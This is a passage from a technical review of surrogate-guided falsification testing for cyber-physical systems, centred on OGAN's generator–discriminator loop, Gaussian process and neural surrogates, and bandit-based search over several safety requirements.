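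Random data was not enough for every requirement. One transmission requirement forbids the car's speed from staying between 50 and 60 for the whole period from 10 to 30 seconds. On this requirement, the variant's success rate was 4%, compared with 48% for normal OGAN. Violating it requires holding the speed in that narrow band, and random tests probably include few examples that come close.

A predictor that is inaccurate over the whole range can therefore still guide the search, but not reliably, since three out of four levitation searches on the looser requirement failed. The average error over the whole range does not show how much the search would gain from better predictions. Separate errors for the lowest interval, or a measure of how well the discriminator ranks the tests there, would be more informative. Peltomäki and Porres studied the effect of better predictions in WOGAN by replacing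 the learned predictor with a perfect one.

### Gaussian processes, which also estimate their own uncertainty

Before OGAN, researchers usually used Gaussian process regression to predict a test's robustness. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function from tests to robustness as random and assumes that its values at any finite set of tests follow a joint normal distribution, in which similar tests usually have strongly correlated values. Conditioning on the results so far gives a mean and a standard deviation for every other test. The mean is the prediction, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty, which is typically small near tests already run and larger far from them.

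Bayesian optimisation uses both numbers to choose the next test. *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to an initial set of results.
2. Choose the test with the best value of an acquisition function, a formula that combines the prediction and its uncertainty.
3. Run that test, add the result to the data, fit the process again and return to step 2.

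A search for low robustness commonly uses the predicted mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation as its acquisition function, and runs the test with the lowest value next. Suppose test A has a predicted robustness of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and test B has 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With a multiple of 2, A gets 0.06 and B gets 0.00, so the tester runs B. B has the higher predicted robustness, but it lies in a less explored region where a violation is more plausible.

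OGAN's discriminator would return only 0.10 and 0.20, and OGAN would prefer A. It explores instead through the initial random tests and, in some configurations, a fixed share of further random tests. OGAN is also more likely to correct a prediction that is too low, because it is likely to run that test and learn the true value. It may never run a test whose prediction is too high.

Gaussian processes have a longer record in this field. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) used them to estimate the average robustness of systems with random behaviour. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) used them to search for violations and reported needing fewer simulations than other approaches. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021) tested robots by fitting the function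 that OGAN's discriminator learns, which maps a test input to its robustness. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) applied Bayesian optimisation to learned controllers, using simulators of different accuracy.

However, the uncertainty estimates depend on assumptions. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) notes that these methods often require many assumptions about the underlying distributions. For example, a typical Gaussian process assumes that robustness varies smoothly with the test, but gear changes can break that assumption. The 2017 work identifies the computation needed for predictions as its main problem, and adds that splitting the input into more pieces increases the number of simulations needed for an accurate model. Kötz and colleagues also criticise Bayesian optimisation for scaling poorly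 with the number of inputs. For the levitation benchmark, with three pieces and at most 1,500 tests, neither the computation nor the number of inputs is a strong reason to prefer a neural network.

Experimental comparisons give mixed results. On the levitation controller, Peltomäki and Porres compare OGAN with S-TaLiRo's results from the 2021 ARCH-COMP competition, where S-TaLiRo used Bayesian optimisation. Each tool ran 50 searches of up to 300 tests. For β = 0.03, both found a violation in 98% of searches, after an average of 68 tests for S-TaLiRo and 76 for OGAN. For β = 0.04, S-TaLiRo succeeded in 4 searches and OGAN in 12, a gap only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. The tools also differ in ways other than their surrogates, so the gap does not show that a neural network predicts robustness better than a Gaussian process.

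The 2024 competition offers another comparison on β = 0.03, in the format with three constant pieces. Moonlight, which used Bayesian optimisation, needed 48.0 simulations on average in the results that Kötz and colleagues collected. EXAMNET, whose discriminator also learns to predict robustness, needed 47.2. Both succeeded in all ten attempts.

On the conventional automatic transmission, the difference looked larger. OGAN needed 22.8 tests, while minBO, an earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes, needed 68.7. But Peltomäki and Porres attribute OGAN's advantage to the nearly constant signals that the new generator produces. They also took minBO's figure from the original article rather than running the algorithm themselves, so the test conditions may have differed.

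### Surrogates that learn the system's behaviour

Much recent work on surrogates trains the model to predict the system's behaviour instead of its robustness. A levitation run sampled every 0.01 time units contains about 4,000 positions of the magnet, but OGAN's discriminator learns only from the single robustness score computed from them. A surrogate of the system's behaviour can learn from all the positions, and the tester can then compute robustness from its predictions.

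Kötz and colleagues do this with a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network computes how quickly the state of the system is changing. For the levitation benchmark, the network has only two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 units. Their method, FalConN, proceeds as follows:

1. Run an initial test and train the network to reproduce the recorded motion.
2. Find a compact mathematical formula that approximates the trained network.
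3. Use an optimiser to find the reference signal that gives the lowest robustness according to the formula.
4. Run that signal on the real simulation. If it does not violate the requirement, add the recording to the data and train again.

The method found violations of both levitation requirements in all ten attempts, after an average of 3.0 simulations for β = 0.03 and 2.4 for β = 0.04. In one example, the optimiser predicted a robustness of −2.13, and the simulation gave −2.014.

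These figures are not directly comparable with OGAN's, because the optimiser could change the reference much more often than three constant pieces allow. That freedom also helped FReaK, a tool in Kötz and colleagues' comparison. For β = 0.04, FReaK needed 30.9 simulations on average in the competition's freer format and 534.0 in the three-piece format. FalConN does not yet handle systems that switch between modes, such as a gearbox.

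None of the surrogates in the 2025 competition were neural networks. FReaK's surrogate converts the recorded signals into a larger set of quantities that evolve approximately linearly, which makes the search for the worst input much easier. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, FReaK had the best results on all three levitation requirements in the freer format. ARIsTEO used a linear model that predicts outputs from recent inputs and outputs, FlexiFal used decision trees, and Ψ-TaLiRo used Bayesian optimisation.

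FlexiFal has a neural version, which Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) describe in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Its network takes the starting state, the pieces of the input signal and a time, and predicts the system's state at that time. The tool then uses existing algorithms for fooling image classifiers and similar networks to search for an input for which the network predicts an unsafe state. It checks each candidate on the real system. If the violation is false, the tool excludes that candidate and searches again, whereas OGAN adds the result to its training data. Kundu and colleagues added decision trees because they found the neural version computationally demanding to train.

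### Attempts to measure a neural surrogate's uncertainty

Checking every candidate on the real system protects the tester from false violations, but the tester still cannot tell before the simulation which predictions are unreliable. Neither Kundu and colleagues nor Kötz and colleagues attach an uncertainty to their predictions.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) joins a neural network that models the physical system to another that computes robustness, and calculates lower and upper bounds on robustness for a whole set of possible behaviours. If the lower bound is above 0, the set is safe and needs no testing. If the upper bound is below 0, the model predicts a violation throughout the set. If 0 lies between the bounds, the result is uncertain, and a conventional falsification tool searches the set.

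The bounds allow for the difference between the network and the real system, but Tsujio and colleagues assume that the tester knows the largest possible difference. If the assumed value is too small, the method may discard a set that contains violations. The method also needs access to the control code, and they tested it on two conventional programs, a water-tank controller and an engine controller.

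Calibrating uncertainty requires comparing predictions with results. If a surrogate gives 90% intervals, for example, about 90% of the true values should fall inside them. Neural networks do not provide such intervals by themselves. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) reviews several ways to obtain them, including deep ensembles, which train several networks from different random starting weights and treat a prediction as uncertain where the networks disagree. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its output varies.

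Researchers already use these techniques for related problems. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares Gaussian processes with neural surrogates that use ensembles or dropout for choosing informative tests of learned robot behaviour. It requires well-calibrated uncertainty from a few real trials, but its goal is to map performance across many conditions, not to find a violation quickly. In fusion research, *Automated simulation-based design via multi-fidelity active learning and optimisation* (2025) trains 25 networks and rescales their disagreement to match the observed errors.

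An ensemble would be easy to add to OGAN because its discriminator is small, but the rescaling might be essential. If every network in the ensemble compresses its predictions into the same narrow range, the predictions will agree while all being wrong. Checking for this requires tests that the networks have not trained on, and each test requires running a simulation. Kötz and colleagues decided against setting aside validation data for that reason.

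Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to construct intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) applies it to robustness values, but to learn requirements from data rather than to falsify them. The standard guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those used to set the intervals. OGAN's generator proposes tests with lower predicted robustness than a typical random test, so intervals based on random tests could be too narrow for the tests that OGAN selects.

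## The generator and the training loop

A trained discriminator can score any test in a fraction of a second, but a tool still needs a way to choose which tests to score. Tools based on Bayesian optimisation run a separate search over the surrogate. OGAN instead trains a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into tests with low predicted robustness.

### The algorithm step by step

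The tester supplies the system under test, the requirement, the signal ranges and an execution budget. With the settings that Peltomäki and Porres used for a budget of 300 tests, OGAN then works as follows:

1. Draw 75 random tests, run them, and store each test with its scaled robustness.
2. Create a new discriminator and a new generator, both with random weights.
3. Train the discriminator on all stored tests.
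4. Freeze the discriminator's weights and update the generator's weights 375 times. Each update draws 32 random vectors from the latent space, turns them into tests, and moves the generator's weights so that the discriminator's predictions for such tests fall towards 0.
5. Generate candidate tests until one has a low enough predicted robustness, and select it.
6. Run the selected test on the system and compute its scaled robustness.
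7. Store the test and its result, and return to step 2.

The search stops at the first violation or when the budget runs out. The tester can also set a time limit.

Because step 2 discards both networks, only the stored tests carry over from one round to the next. In the 2022 version of the algorithm, Peltomäki and Porres created the networks once and kept training them. Starting again each round takes more computation, but the weights cannot retain a bad fit from an early round, when there were few tests to learn from.

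Training adds noticeable time when the simulation is fast. On the looser levitation requirement (β = 0.04), training took about 2.0 seconds per test, averaged over the whole search, while running a test took about 1.1 seconds. If a simulation took several minutes, the same training time would hardly matter.

OGAN chooses the whole test, which consists of three reference heights for the magnet, before the run begins and does not adjust it in response to the magnet's movement. It can therefore be used on physical hardware that has to run in real time and cannot pause while a network computes the next input.

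The loop may fail to find a violation even if one exists. Peltomäki and Porres note that it can get stuck in a local minimum, where small changes to the generator no longer lower the predictions even though much better tests exist elsewhere.

### The generator's objective and its gradient

Let z be a random vector from the latent space and θ the generator's weights. The generator produces the test x = G(z), and the discriminator predicts the scaled robustness s = D(x). Step 4 minimises the average

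J(θ) = (1/32) · Σ L( D(G(zᵢ)), 0 )

over the 32 random vectors in a batch. L is the loss that OGAN also uses to train the discriminator, a squared error on a stretched scale. The second argument, 0, is the target, since a scaled robustness of 0 means a violation.

To update the weights, the training procedure needs to know how the loss changes with θ. For a single random vector, the chain rule gives

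∂L/∂θ = L′(s) · ∇D(x) · ∂G(z)/∂θ.

The matrix ∂G(z)/∂θ contains the rate at which each entry of the test changes with each weight of the generator. The gradient ∇D(x) contains, for each entry of the test, the rate at which the predicted robustness changes with that entry. L′(s) is a single number, the rate at which the loss changes with the prediction.

The system under test does not appear in this formula. A simulation returns a robustness value but no slope, and OGAN runs no simulations while it trains the generator. The generator therefore learns about the magnet only through the discriminator. ∇D(x) determines the direction in which an update pushes each test, and L′(s) determines only how strongly. If that direction is wrong, the generator will move towards safe tests. If the discriminator is flat around the current tests, the generator gets almost no guidance, even when a real violation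 is close by.

This also explains how a discriminator with large errors can still be useful. The network in the earlier example predicts 0.4 + 0.2y when the true value is y. Its predictions are badly off, but its gradient points in the correct direction and is only five times too small. Adam, the optimisation method that OGAN uses for both networks, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a constant factor of five makes little difference.

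The stretched scale affects which tests in a batch have the most influence on training. The discriminator's output passes through a sigmoid, which flattens out near 0, so its slope tends to be small for tests with low predictions. With an ordinary squared error, a test with a prediction of 0.5 would count about 14 times as much in an update as an otherwise similar test with a prediction of 0.1. With OGAN's loss, it counts about twice as much. Training can therefore keep improving tests that already look promising, instead of almost entirely the poor ones.

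Peltomäki and Porres describe the ideal generator as one that produces all violating tests equally often. The objective J does not reward this, because a generator can achieve the lowest possible J by ignoring z and always returning the one test with the lowest predicted robustness. GAN researchers use the term "mode collapse" for a generator that produces nearly the same output every time.

### Settings

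The latent space consists of vectors of 20 numbers, each between −1 and 1. Peltomäki and Porres reason that a network learns to map a large space to a small one more easily than the reverse. Their tests have between 3 and 40 entries, and they chose 20 as a compromise. For the levitation controller, the generator turns 20 random numbers into three reference heights. For the line of chasing cars, it turns 20 numbers into 40, so the tests a trained generator can produce form at most a 20-dimensional surface within the 40-dimensional space of tests.

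The generator is a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 128 units each. The hidden units use the same activation function as the discriminator's convolutional layers, and the output layer uses the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every entry of a test between −1 and 1. The levitation version has about 36,000 weights.

Each round of training consists of 375 updates of 32 vectors each, for a total of 12,000 generated tests. The discriminator alone scores these tests. The learning rate is 0.0001. Peltomäki and Porres write that this much training overfits the generator to the discriminator to some degree, so the resulting tests are quite similar to each other. They accept this because OGAN needs only one violation, but they add that the discriminator must be good. If its predictions are wrong in the region where the generated tests are concentrated, nearly all the candidates in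 that round will be wrong in the same way.

### Choosing which candidate to run

Even a trained generator produces some tests that look better than others, so OGAN generates several and compares their predictions with a rising threshold. The threshold starts at 0. After each new candidate, OGAN replaces the threshold t by 1 − α·(1 − t), with α = 0.95. After k candidates it is therefore

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

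OGAN stops as soon as the lowest prediction so far is at or below the threshold, and runs the candidate with that prediction.

| Candidates generated | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.64 |
| 45 | 0.90 |

If the first candidate has a prediction of 0.03, OGAN runs it immediately. If the discriminator's predictions never fall below 0.4, a fixed threshold such as 0.1 would reject every candidate. The rising threshold reaches 0.40 at the tenth candidate, so OGAN can then run the best of the ten. An α closer to 1 makes the choice more selective. With α = 0.99, the threshold reaches 0.40 only at the 51st candidate.

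The 2021 version by Porres and colleagues already used the factor 0.95, but it compared only the newest candidate with the threshold and discarded the previous ones. The 2022 version did the same and raised the threshold by a fixed amount each time. The current version keeps all the candidates of the round in a queue, so it can return to an earlier one once the threshold has risen far enough.

A simpler algorithm omits the generator, draws candidate tests at random and uses the discriminator to pick the best. Porres and colleagues, who had developed such an algorithm earlier, compared it with the GAN version on their small computer board, a system without a controller. Each algorithm made ten runs of 200 tests, and the first 50 tests in each run were random. The GAN version generated an average of 2.45 candidates for each test it ran. The simpler algorithm needed 25.4 when it drew candidates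 in groups of 4, and 142,816 when it drew them in groups of 32,000.

The quality of the selected tests matters more than having fewer candidates, because predictions take little compute. With groups of 32,000, the simpler algorithm improved faster at first, and the GAN version overtook it only after about 100 further tests. Porres and colleagues suspect that the GAN version started slowly because it had two networks to train.

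A group of 32,000 candidates is almost 7 per cent of the board's 479,600 settings. When a test has twelve or forty continuous entries, random candidates cannot cover the space of possible tests nearly as densely, so a generator could have a larger advantage.

The generator can also be based on a diffusion model, which produces samples by removing noise from random numbers in many small steps. The Åbo group has developed a test generator of this kind using its software library for building such tools, according to *stgem* (2025), which describes the library.

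### Random tests during the search

The number of initial random tests is hard to choose in advance. A large number wastes simulations if violations are common, but the discriminator may need many random tests to roughly model the whole input space if violations are rare. OGAN therefore has a setting P, the probability that a round runs a new random test instead of a generated one. A tester can start with few random tests and use P to add more throughout the search. These later tests also reach regions that the discriminator wrongly predicts are safe, where the generator would not produce tests.

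Peltomäki and Porres set P to 0 for a budget of 300 tests and to 0.21 for a budget of 1,500. With the larger budget, about 299 of the 1,425 tests after the initial 75 are random. Counting the initial 75, random tests make up about a quarter of the budget, as they do in the 300-test searches.

Up to the 300th test, the two configurations had similar success rates, and Peltomäki and Porres conclude that the extra exploration did no harm. The comparison is weak evidence on whether it helped. With P = 0.21, random tests had replaced only about 47 generated ones by then, and any benefit would probably show later, when a search without the extra exploration has been stuck for a long time.

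They also checked whether the initial tests should be spread more evenly. Uniform sampling draws every entry independently, so some parts of a range may get several tests and others none. Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each entry into 75 equal slices and puts exactly one of the 75 tests in each slice. Across fourteen requirements with 50 searches each, the two methods differed clearly on only one, which limits the speed of the car with the conventional automatic transmission to 120 for the first 20 seconds. OGAN violated it in 82% of searches with uniform sampling and 70% with Latin hypercube sampling (p = 0.014). This is weak evidence for uniform sampling, because fourteen comparisons would produce at least one p-value this small by chance about one time in six. On the two levitation requirements, the p-values were 0.21 and 0.61.

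### One round on the levitation controller

The following example goes through a round for the looser levitation requirement. All predictions, slopes and simulation results in it are invented.

Suppose the 75 random tests have all passed. The lowest scaled robustness among them is 0.08, from the test (−0.8, 0.8, −0.5), whose references are 1.2, 2.8 and 1.5. OGAN trains a new discriminator on these results and creates a new generator.

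Before training, the generator turns one random vector z into the test (0.05, −0.02, 0.04), which means references of 2.05, 1.98 and 2.04. The magnet barely has to move, and the discriminator predicts 0.50. The gradient of the prediction with respect to the test is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), so raising the second entry by 0.1 would lower the prediction by about 0.02, and raising either of the others by 0.1 would increase it by about 0.01.

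At a prediction of 0.50, L′ is about 36. Multiplying the slope by L′ gives (3.6, −7.2, 3.6), the rate at which the loss changes with each entry. The update adjusts the generator's weights to lower the first and third references and raise the second, which makes both jumps larger. After 375 such updates, the generator turns the same z into (−0.70, 0.92, −0.61), which gives references of 1.30, 2.92 and 1.39.

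OGAN now generates candidates, of which this test happens to be the second:

| Candidate | Prediction | Lowest prediction so far | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After the fifth candidate, the threshold exceeds 0.22, so OGAN runs the second candidate. The 2021 and 2022 versions would have rejected the fifth candidate and continued generating candidates, because they did not store the second.

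In the simulation, the magnet settles with a margin of 0.015. Dividing by the largest possible margin, 0.125, gives a scaled robustness of 0.12, so the test passes. OGAN stores the test as the 76th training example. The discriminator's prediction of 0.22 was too high, and the next discriminator will probably predict lower values for large jumps up and back.

If the result had been 0.40, the prediction would have been too low. The next discriminator would tend to predict higher values in this region, and the next generator would be more likely to produce tests elsewhere. For this reason, Peltomäki and Porres expect generated tests to be better training data than random ones, which may reveal nothing useful. A generated test that turns out to be safe reveals a prediction error in the region where the search is concentrated.

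### Keeping generated tests out of the training data

Peltomäki and Porres checked this expectation with the altered version of OGAN described earlier, whose discriminator is trained only on random tests. Both versions add one training example per round, but from different sources.

The altered version counts a random test and a generated test together as one execution. With 75 initial tests and 225 further rounds, it can therefore run 525 simulations within a nominal budget of 300 executions.

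Each version ran 50 searches per requirement. With uniform sampling, the falsification rate fell from 48% to 4% on ATX2, which forbids the transmission car from holding a speed between 50 and 60, but stayed at 24% on the looser levitation requirement. On the F-16 ground collision system, the rate fell from 36% to 20%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On AT1, which requires the transmission car to stay below 120 for 20 seconds, the version with uniform sampling did slightly better than ordinary OGAN.

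On seven others, including the stricter levitation requirement, both versions succeeded in nearly every search, which left little room for a difference.

The contrast between AT1 and ATX2 suggests that generated tests are needed when random tests don't show which inputs bring the car closer to a violation. Violating AT1 means exceeding 120 within 20 seconds, which takes a lot of throttle and little brake. Random tests almost never go that far, but they probably show that more throttle brings the car closer to the limit, so the generator only has to continue in that direction. Violating ATX2 means holding the speed between 50 and 60 for 20 seconds, which requires balancing throttle and brake so that the car is neither too fast nor too slow. The discriminator needs examples close to that balance to learn a useful slope, and they come mainly from the generator.

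Results on another transmission requirement show that a generator without this feedback can do worse than random search. If the engine stays below 4,500 revolutions per minute, the car must stay below a speed of 80 for the whole 30 seconds. Random search found a violation in 86% of searches and ordinary OGAN in 88%, but Peltomäki and Porres report that the altered version performed "very poorly". Its generator must have kept proposing safe tests where random ones would have found a violation. The discriminator was never trained on the results of those tests, so its mistake could be corrected only if a random test happened to land nearby.

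Peltomäki and Porres conclude that training on generated tests is a good design choice without apparent drawbacks. For conventional controllers, the large losses on two requirements outweigh the small gain on AT1. There is much less evidence for neural-network controllers, because the magnet was the only such system in the experiment. On the looser requirement, the versions differed only with Latin hypercube sampling, and that difference (20% against 10%) could easily be due to chance.

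### In what sense the networks are adversaries

Porres and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the generator and the discriminator "are in a game", as in a traditional GAN. The generator learns to produce tests that the discriminator will accept, while the discriminator learns to reject poor tests.

OGAN's generator and discriminator do not compete within a single round. A perfect discriminator would be ideal for the generator, because following its slope downwards would always lead towards tests with lower true robustness. In an ordinary GAN, a discriminator that recognises every fake with certainty gives the generator little to learn from, because its output is almost flat around the fakes.

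Over several rounds, however, the generator acts somewhat like an opponent. Because it is trained to find the lowest predictions, it also finds tests whose predictions are wrongly low, much as an attack on an image classifier looks for images that the classifier mislabels. Running such a test exposes the mistake, and the next discriminator trains on the correct value. The altered version of OGAN lacks this exchange, which is probably why it did so badly on two transmission requirements.

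OGAN's design is arguably closer to actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one network chooses actions and another predicts how well they will turn out. CRLFal, a newcomer to the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, uses such a method for falsification. Khandait and colleagues describe an actor network that produces the input and a critic network that estimates the total future reward, which is higher when the system's behaviour contributes more to a violation. CRLFal builds on deep deterministic policy gradient, in which the actor learns from the critic's slope just as OGAN's generator learns from the discriminator's. But CRLFal's actor chooses each part of the input after observing the system's response so far, whereas OGAN's generator receives only random numbers and produces the whole test at once.

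## Searching for violations of several requirements at once

Most controllers have to meet more than one safety requirement. Simulations are slow, but computing a recorded simulation's robustness for one more requirement takes very little time. *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* (Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos, 2021) explains that testers therefore often join the requirements with "and" and test them together. A test violates the joint requirement if it violates any one of them, and the joint requirement's robustness is the smallest of the individual values.

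### How the minimum hides a requirement

The scale problem also affects requirements joined with "and", because taking the smallest value discards the others. In an example from Mathesen and colleagues, a car must always stay below 20 mph and its engine below 4,000 rpm. The speed margin is never more than 20, so the search gets no information about the engine until the engine is within 20 rpm of its limit, even if the engine limit is easier to violate.

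Putting the requirements on a common scale reduces this masking but does not always remove it. Suppose that requirement A always holds by a small margin and no test can violate it, while some tests do violate requirement B. Three tests might give these (invented) scaled values:

| Test | A | B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

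Test 2 is by far the closest to a violation of B, but it has the highest minimum. A discriminator that learns only the minimum would steer the generator towards test 3, where there are no violations to find.

The remedy is to model the robustness of each requirement separately. Mathesen and colleagues do this in minBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that fits one Gaussian process per requirement. For each requirement, minBO finds the test with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the test should lower the minimum robustness found so far across all requirements. It then runs the most promising of these tests.

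minBO was tested on the F-16 ground collision system, which has a conventional controller, with three requirements whose robustness values have very different scales. It found a violation in all 50 searches, after 16.3 simulations on average. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which used only the minimum of the three robustness values, found one in 38 searches, and those took 24.5 simulations on average.

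### One GAN or several

In their 2022 paper, Peltomäki and Porres apply the same idea to OGAN and compare three algorithms. All three keep OGAN's basic training loop.

Algorithm 1 is an ordinary OGAN for the joint requirement, so its discriminator learns only the minimum.

Algorithm 2 trains a separate generator and discriminator for each requirement. Each simulated test becomes a training example for every discriminator, labelled with the robustness value for that discriminator's requirement. To choose the next test, the algorithm has each generator propose a candidate and the matching discriminator predict the candidate's robustness. It then applies OGAN's rising threshold to the lowest prediction.

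With ten requirements, Algorithm 2 trains ten pairs of networks in every round. A single violation of the easiest requirement would end the search, but the tester does not know in advance which one that is, so much of the training may go into requirements that are hard or impossible to violate.

Peltomäki and Porres compare this to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but trying the others costs money. Algorithm 3 makes a similar trade-off between requirements:

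1. During a warm-up period, run Algorithm 2 for a fixed share of the budget. After each simulation, give a point to the requirement with the lowest robustness.
2. Choose one requirement at random, with probabilities proportional to the points.
3. Train only that requirement's pair of networks, on all the tests so far, and use it to generate the next test.
4. Run the test, compute the robustness for every requirement, give a point to the lowest and return to step 2.

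If three requirements have 3, 5 and 12 points after the warm-up, Algorithm 3 chooses them with probabilities of 15%, 25% and 60%, so it puts most of its effort into the third but can still choose the others. The point in step 4 may go to a requirement other than the chosen one because each simulation gives a result for all of them, whereas a gambler learns only about the machine just played.

The warm-up matters because the first few points could easily favour the wrong requirement. A requirement with no points could not be chosen in step 2 until a test generated for another requirement happened to give it the lowest robustness.

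Zhang and colleagues had already used a bandit in 2019 to choose which part of a formula to work on, but they searched with hill climbing instead of GANs. Their method handles only two parts, whereas Algorithms 2 and 3 accept any number of requirements joined with "and".

Separate networks remove the masking from the training data, but the algorithms still compare robustness values across requirements when choosing what to do next. In the example with the 20 mph limit, the speed requirement would collect nearly all the points in Algorithm 3, even if only the engine limit could fail. Requirement A in the table would also keep collecting points, because the rule favors low robustness values regardless of whether they are likely to fall further. Peltomäki and Porres acknowledge that success depends on the requirements and the initial random search, and leave a better selection rule as an open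 problem.

### A synthetic test with misleading low points

Peltomäki and Porres compared the three algorithms on a mathematical function that Mathesen and colleagues had designed. There is no controller or physical system. A test consists of three numbers between −15 and 15, and the function returns three values:

- h₁ = 305 − 100·Σ sin(xᵢ/3)
- h₂ = 230 − 75·Σ cos(xᵢ/2.5 + 15)
- h₃ = Σ (xᵢ − 7)² − Σ cos((xᵢ − 7)/2.75)

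The requirement is that all three values stay above 0, and each value serves as its own robustness. Since h₁ and h₂ never fall below 5, only h₃ can violate the requirement. h₃ reaches −3 at (7, 7, 7) and is negative only within about 1.7 of that point, a region covering about 0.07% of the allowed space. A search of 80 uniformly random tests would hit this region roughly 6% of the time.

The minimum of the three values is a poor guide to this region. Within the allowed range, h₁ and h₂ each fall to 5 at eight points, and h₃ is higher than 5 at all sixteen. An algorithm that uses only the minimum can therefore be misled by sixteen low points that are not violations. One of them, near (4.7, 4.7, 4.7), is only about 4 units from the violation.

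Each algorithm ran 50 times with a budget of 80 executions, 20 of them random:

| | Algorithm 1: one GAN | Algorithm 2: one GAN per requirement | Algorithm 3: one trained per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that found a violation | 16 (32%) | 39 (78%) | 46 (92%) |
| Mean of the lowest values found | 3.39 | −1.00 | −1.67 |

The gap between Algorithms 1 and 2 is far too large to be chance, so modelling the requirements separately helps on this function. The evidence that the bandit improves the results further is weaker. Peltomäki and Porres report p = 0.05 for the difference between 78% and 92%, using a test that relies on a large-sample approximation. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need that approximation, gives about 0.09 for the same counts. The paper's comparison of the lowest values found by the two algorithms gives p = 0.02.

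Algorithm 3 also saves training time because, after the warm-up, it trains one pair of networks per round instead of three. This saving hardly matters when the simulator is slow, and the bandit is then worth using only if it needs fewer tests.

In published results on the same function, minBO's best value after 80 tests was on average 3.68 above what Mathesen and colleagues took to be the lowest possible value. They give that lowest value as 0, but their formula gives −3, so minBO's average best value was either 3.68 or 0.68. Both are worse than Algorithm 2's −1.00. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran their experiments separately and with slightly different numbers of initial tests, but it does use a problem where masking matters.

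### The transmission test and the comparison with minBO

The better-known comparison uses the car with the conventional automatic transmission. Its three requirements apply only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for the whole 30 seconds. In that case, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds, below 50 for the first 8 and below 65 for the first 20.

Peltomäki and Porres ran only Algorithm 1 on this system, and it found a violation in all 50 searches. It took 22.8 executions on average, 20 of them random. The minBO average of 68.7, compared with this figure earlier, covers only the 48 of 50 minBO searches that succeeded.

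This result does not show how to handle several requirements, because Algorithm 1 uses only the minimum robustness value. Masking was also not a problem here. Mathesen and colleagues note that the three requirements are so similar that their robustness values share a scale. In their experiment, ordinary Bayesian optimisation, with a mean of 65.8 simulations and 49 successes, did about as well as minBO.

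The random tests probably found few of the violations. In their later OGAN paper, Peltomäki and Porres tested the three requirements separately, and random searches of 300 tests each found violations in 50%, 16% and 28% of cases. At those rates, 20 random tests would violate at least one requirement in no more than about 8% of searches. The generator must usually have succeeded within its first few attempts.

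Peltomäki and Porres credit the nearly constant, mid-range signals that a newly trained generator proposes, and the form of the requirements makes this plausible. A violation needs enough throttle to make the car fast but not enough to push the engine past 3,000 rpm at any time, because the requirements no longer apply above that limit. A random test draws six throttle levels, and a single high one can push the engine past the limit. If, say, any throttle above 60 did so, only about 5% of random tests would stay below 60 in all six pieces, while a constant throttle of 50 always would.

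There is some support for this in ATheNA, a competing tool that combines robustness with hints its users write by hand. Khandait and colleagues list its hints for the 2024 competition. For these requirements, the hint is to keep the average throttle close to 45%, near the middle of the range. But it also favours as little braking as possible, whereas a generator that starts in the middle would have the brake half on.

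If the explanation is right, the difference between 22.8 and 68.7 arises mostly because an almost untrained generator happens to suit this benchmark. A useful control would have been to run a constant, mid-range signal straight after the random tests, without any networks. If that had succeeded about as quickly, it would suggest that the trained discriminator contributed little to the result.

The robustness function also differs. Peltomäki and Porres wrote one by hand for this test because engine speed and car speed have such different scales. If the engine reaches 3,000 rpm or more, the value is its peak speed divided by 3,000, minus ½, which is at least 0.5. If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the value for the first requirement is ½·(35 − peak car speed)/35, which is at most 0.5. For example, an engine peak of 3,300 rpm gives 0.6, while an engine peak of 2,900 rpm with a peak car speed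 of 28 gives 0.1. The function therefore guides the search first to keep the engine speed down and then to raise the car's speed.

The later version of OGAN did not fully repeat this quick success. On the three requirements separately, it needed 88.0, 132.4 and 92.3 tests on average, with a random phase of 75 tests, so the second requirement took about 57 tests beyond that phase. The joint requirement is easier because violating any of the three is enough. The later version also used a different robustness scale and began each round with new networks. Peltomäki and Porres called the 2022 comparison with minBO "only indicative" and asked for a larger set of problems.

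### What followed

Neither 2022 experiment involved a neural-network controller, but ARCH-COMP has a joint requirement for one. It applies to the levitation controller with the reference held between 1.95 and 2.05, and has three parts:

- The magnet must rise above 3.2 at some point in the first time unit.
- It must then stay between 1.75 and 2.25 for half a time unit, starting between times 1 and 1.5.
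- From time 2 to time 3, it must stay between 1.825 and 2.175.

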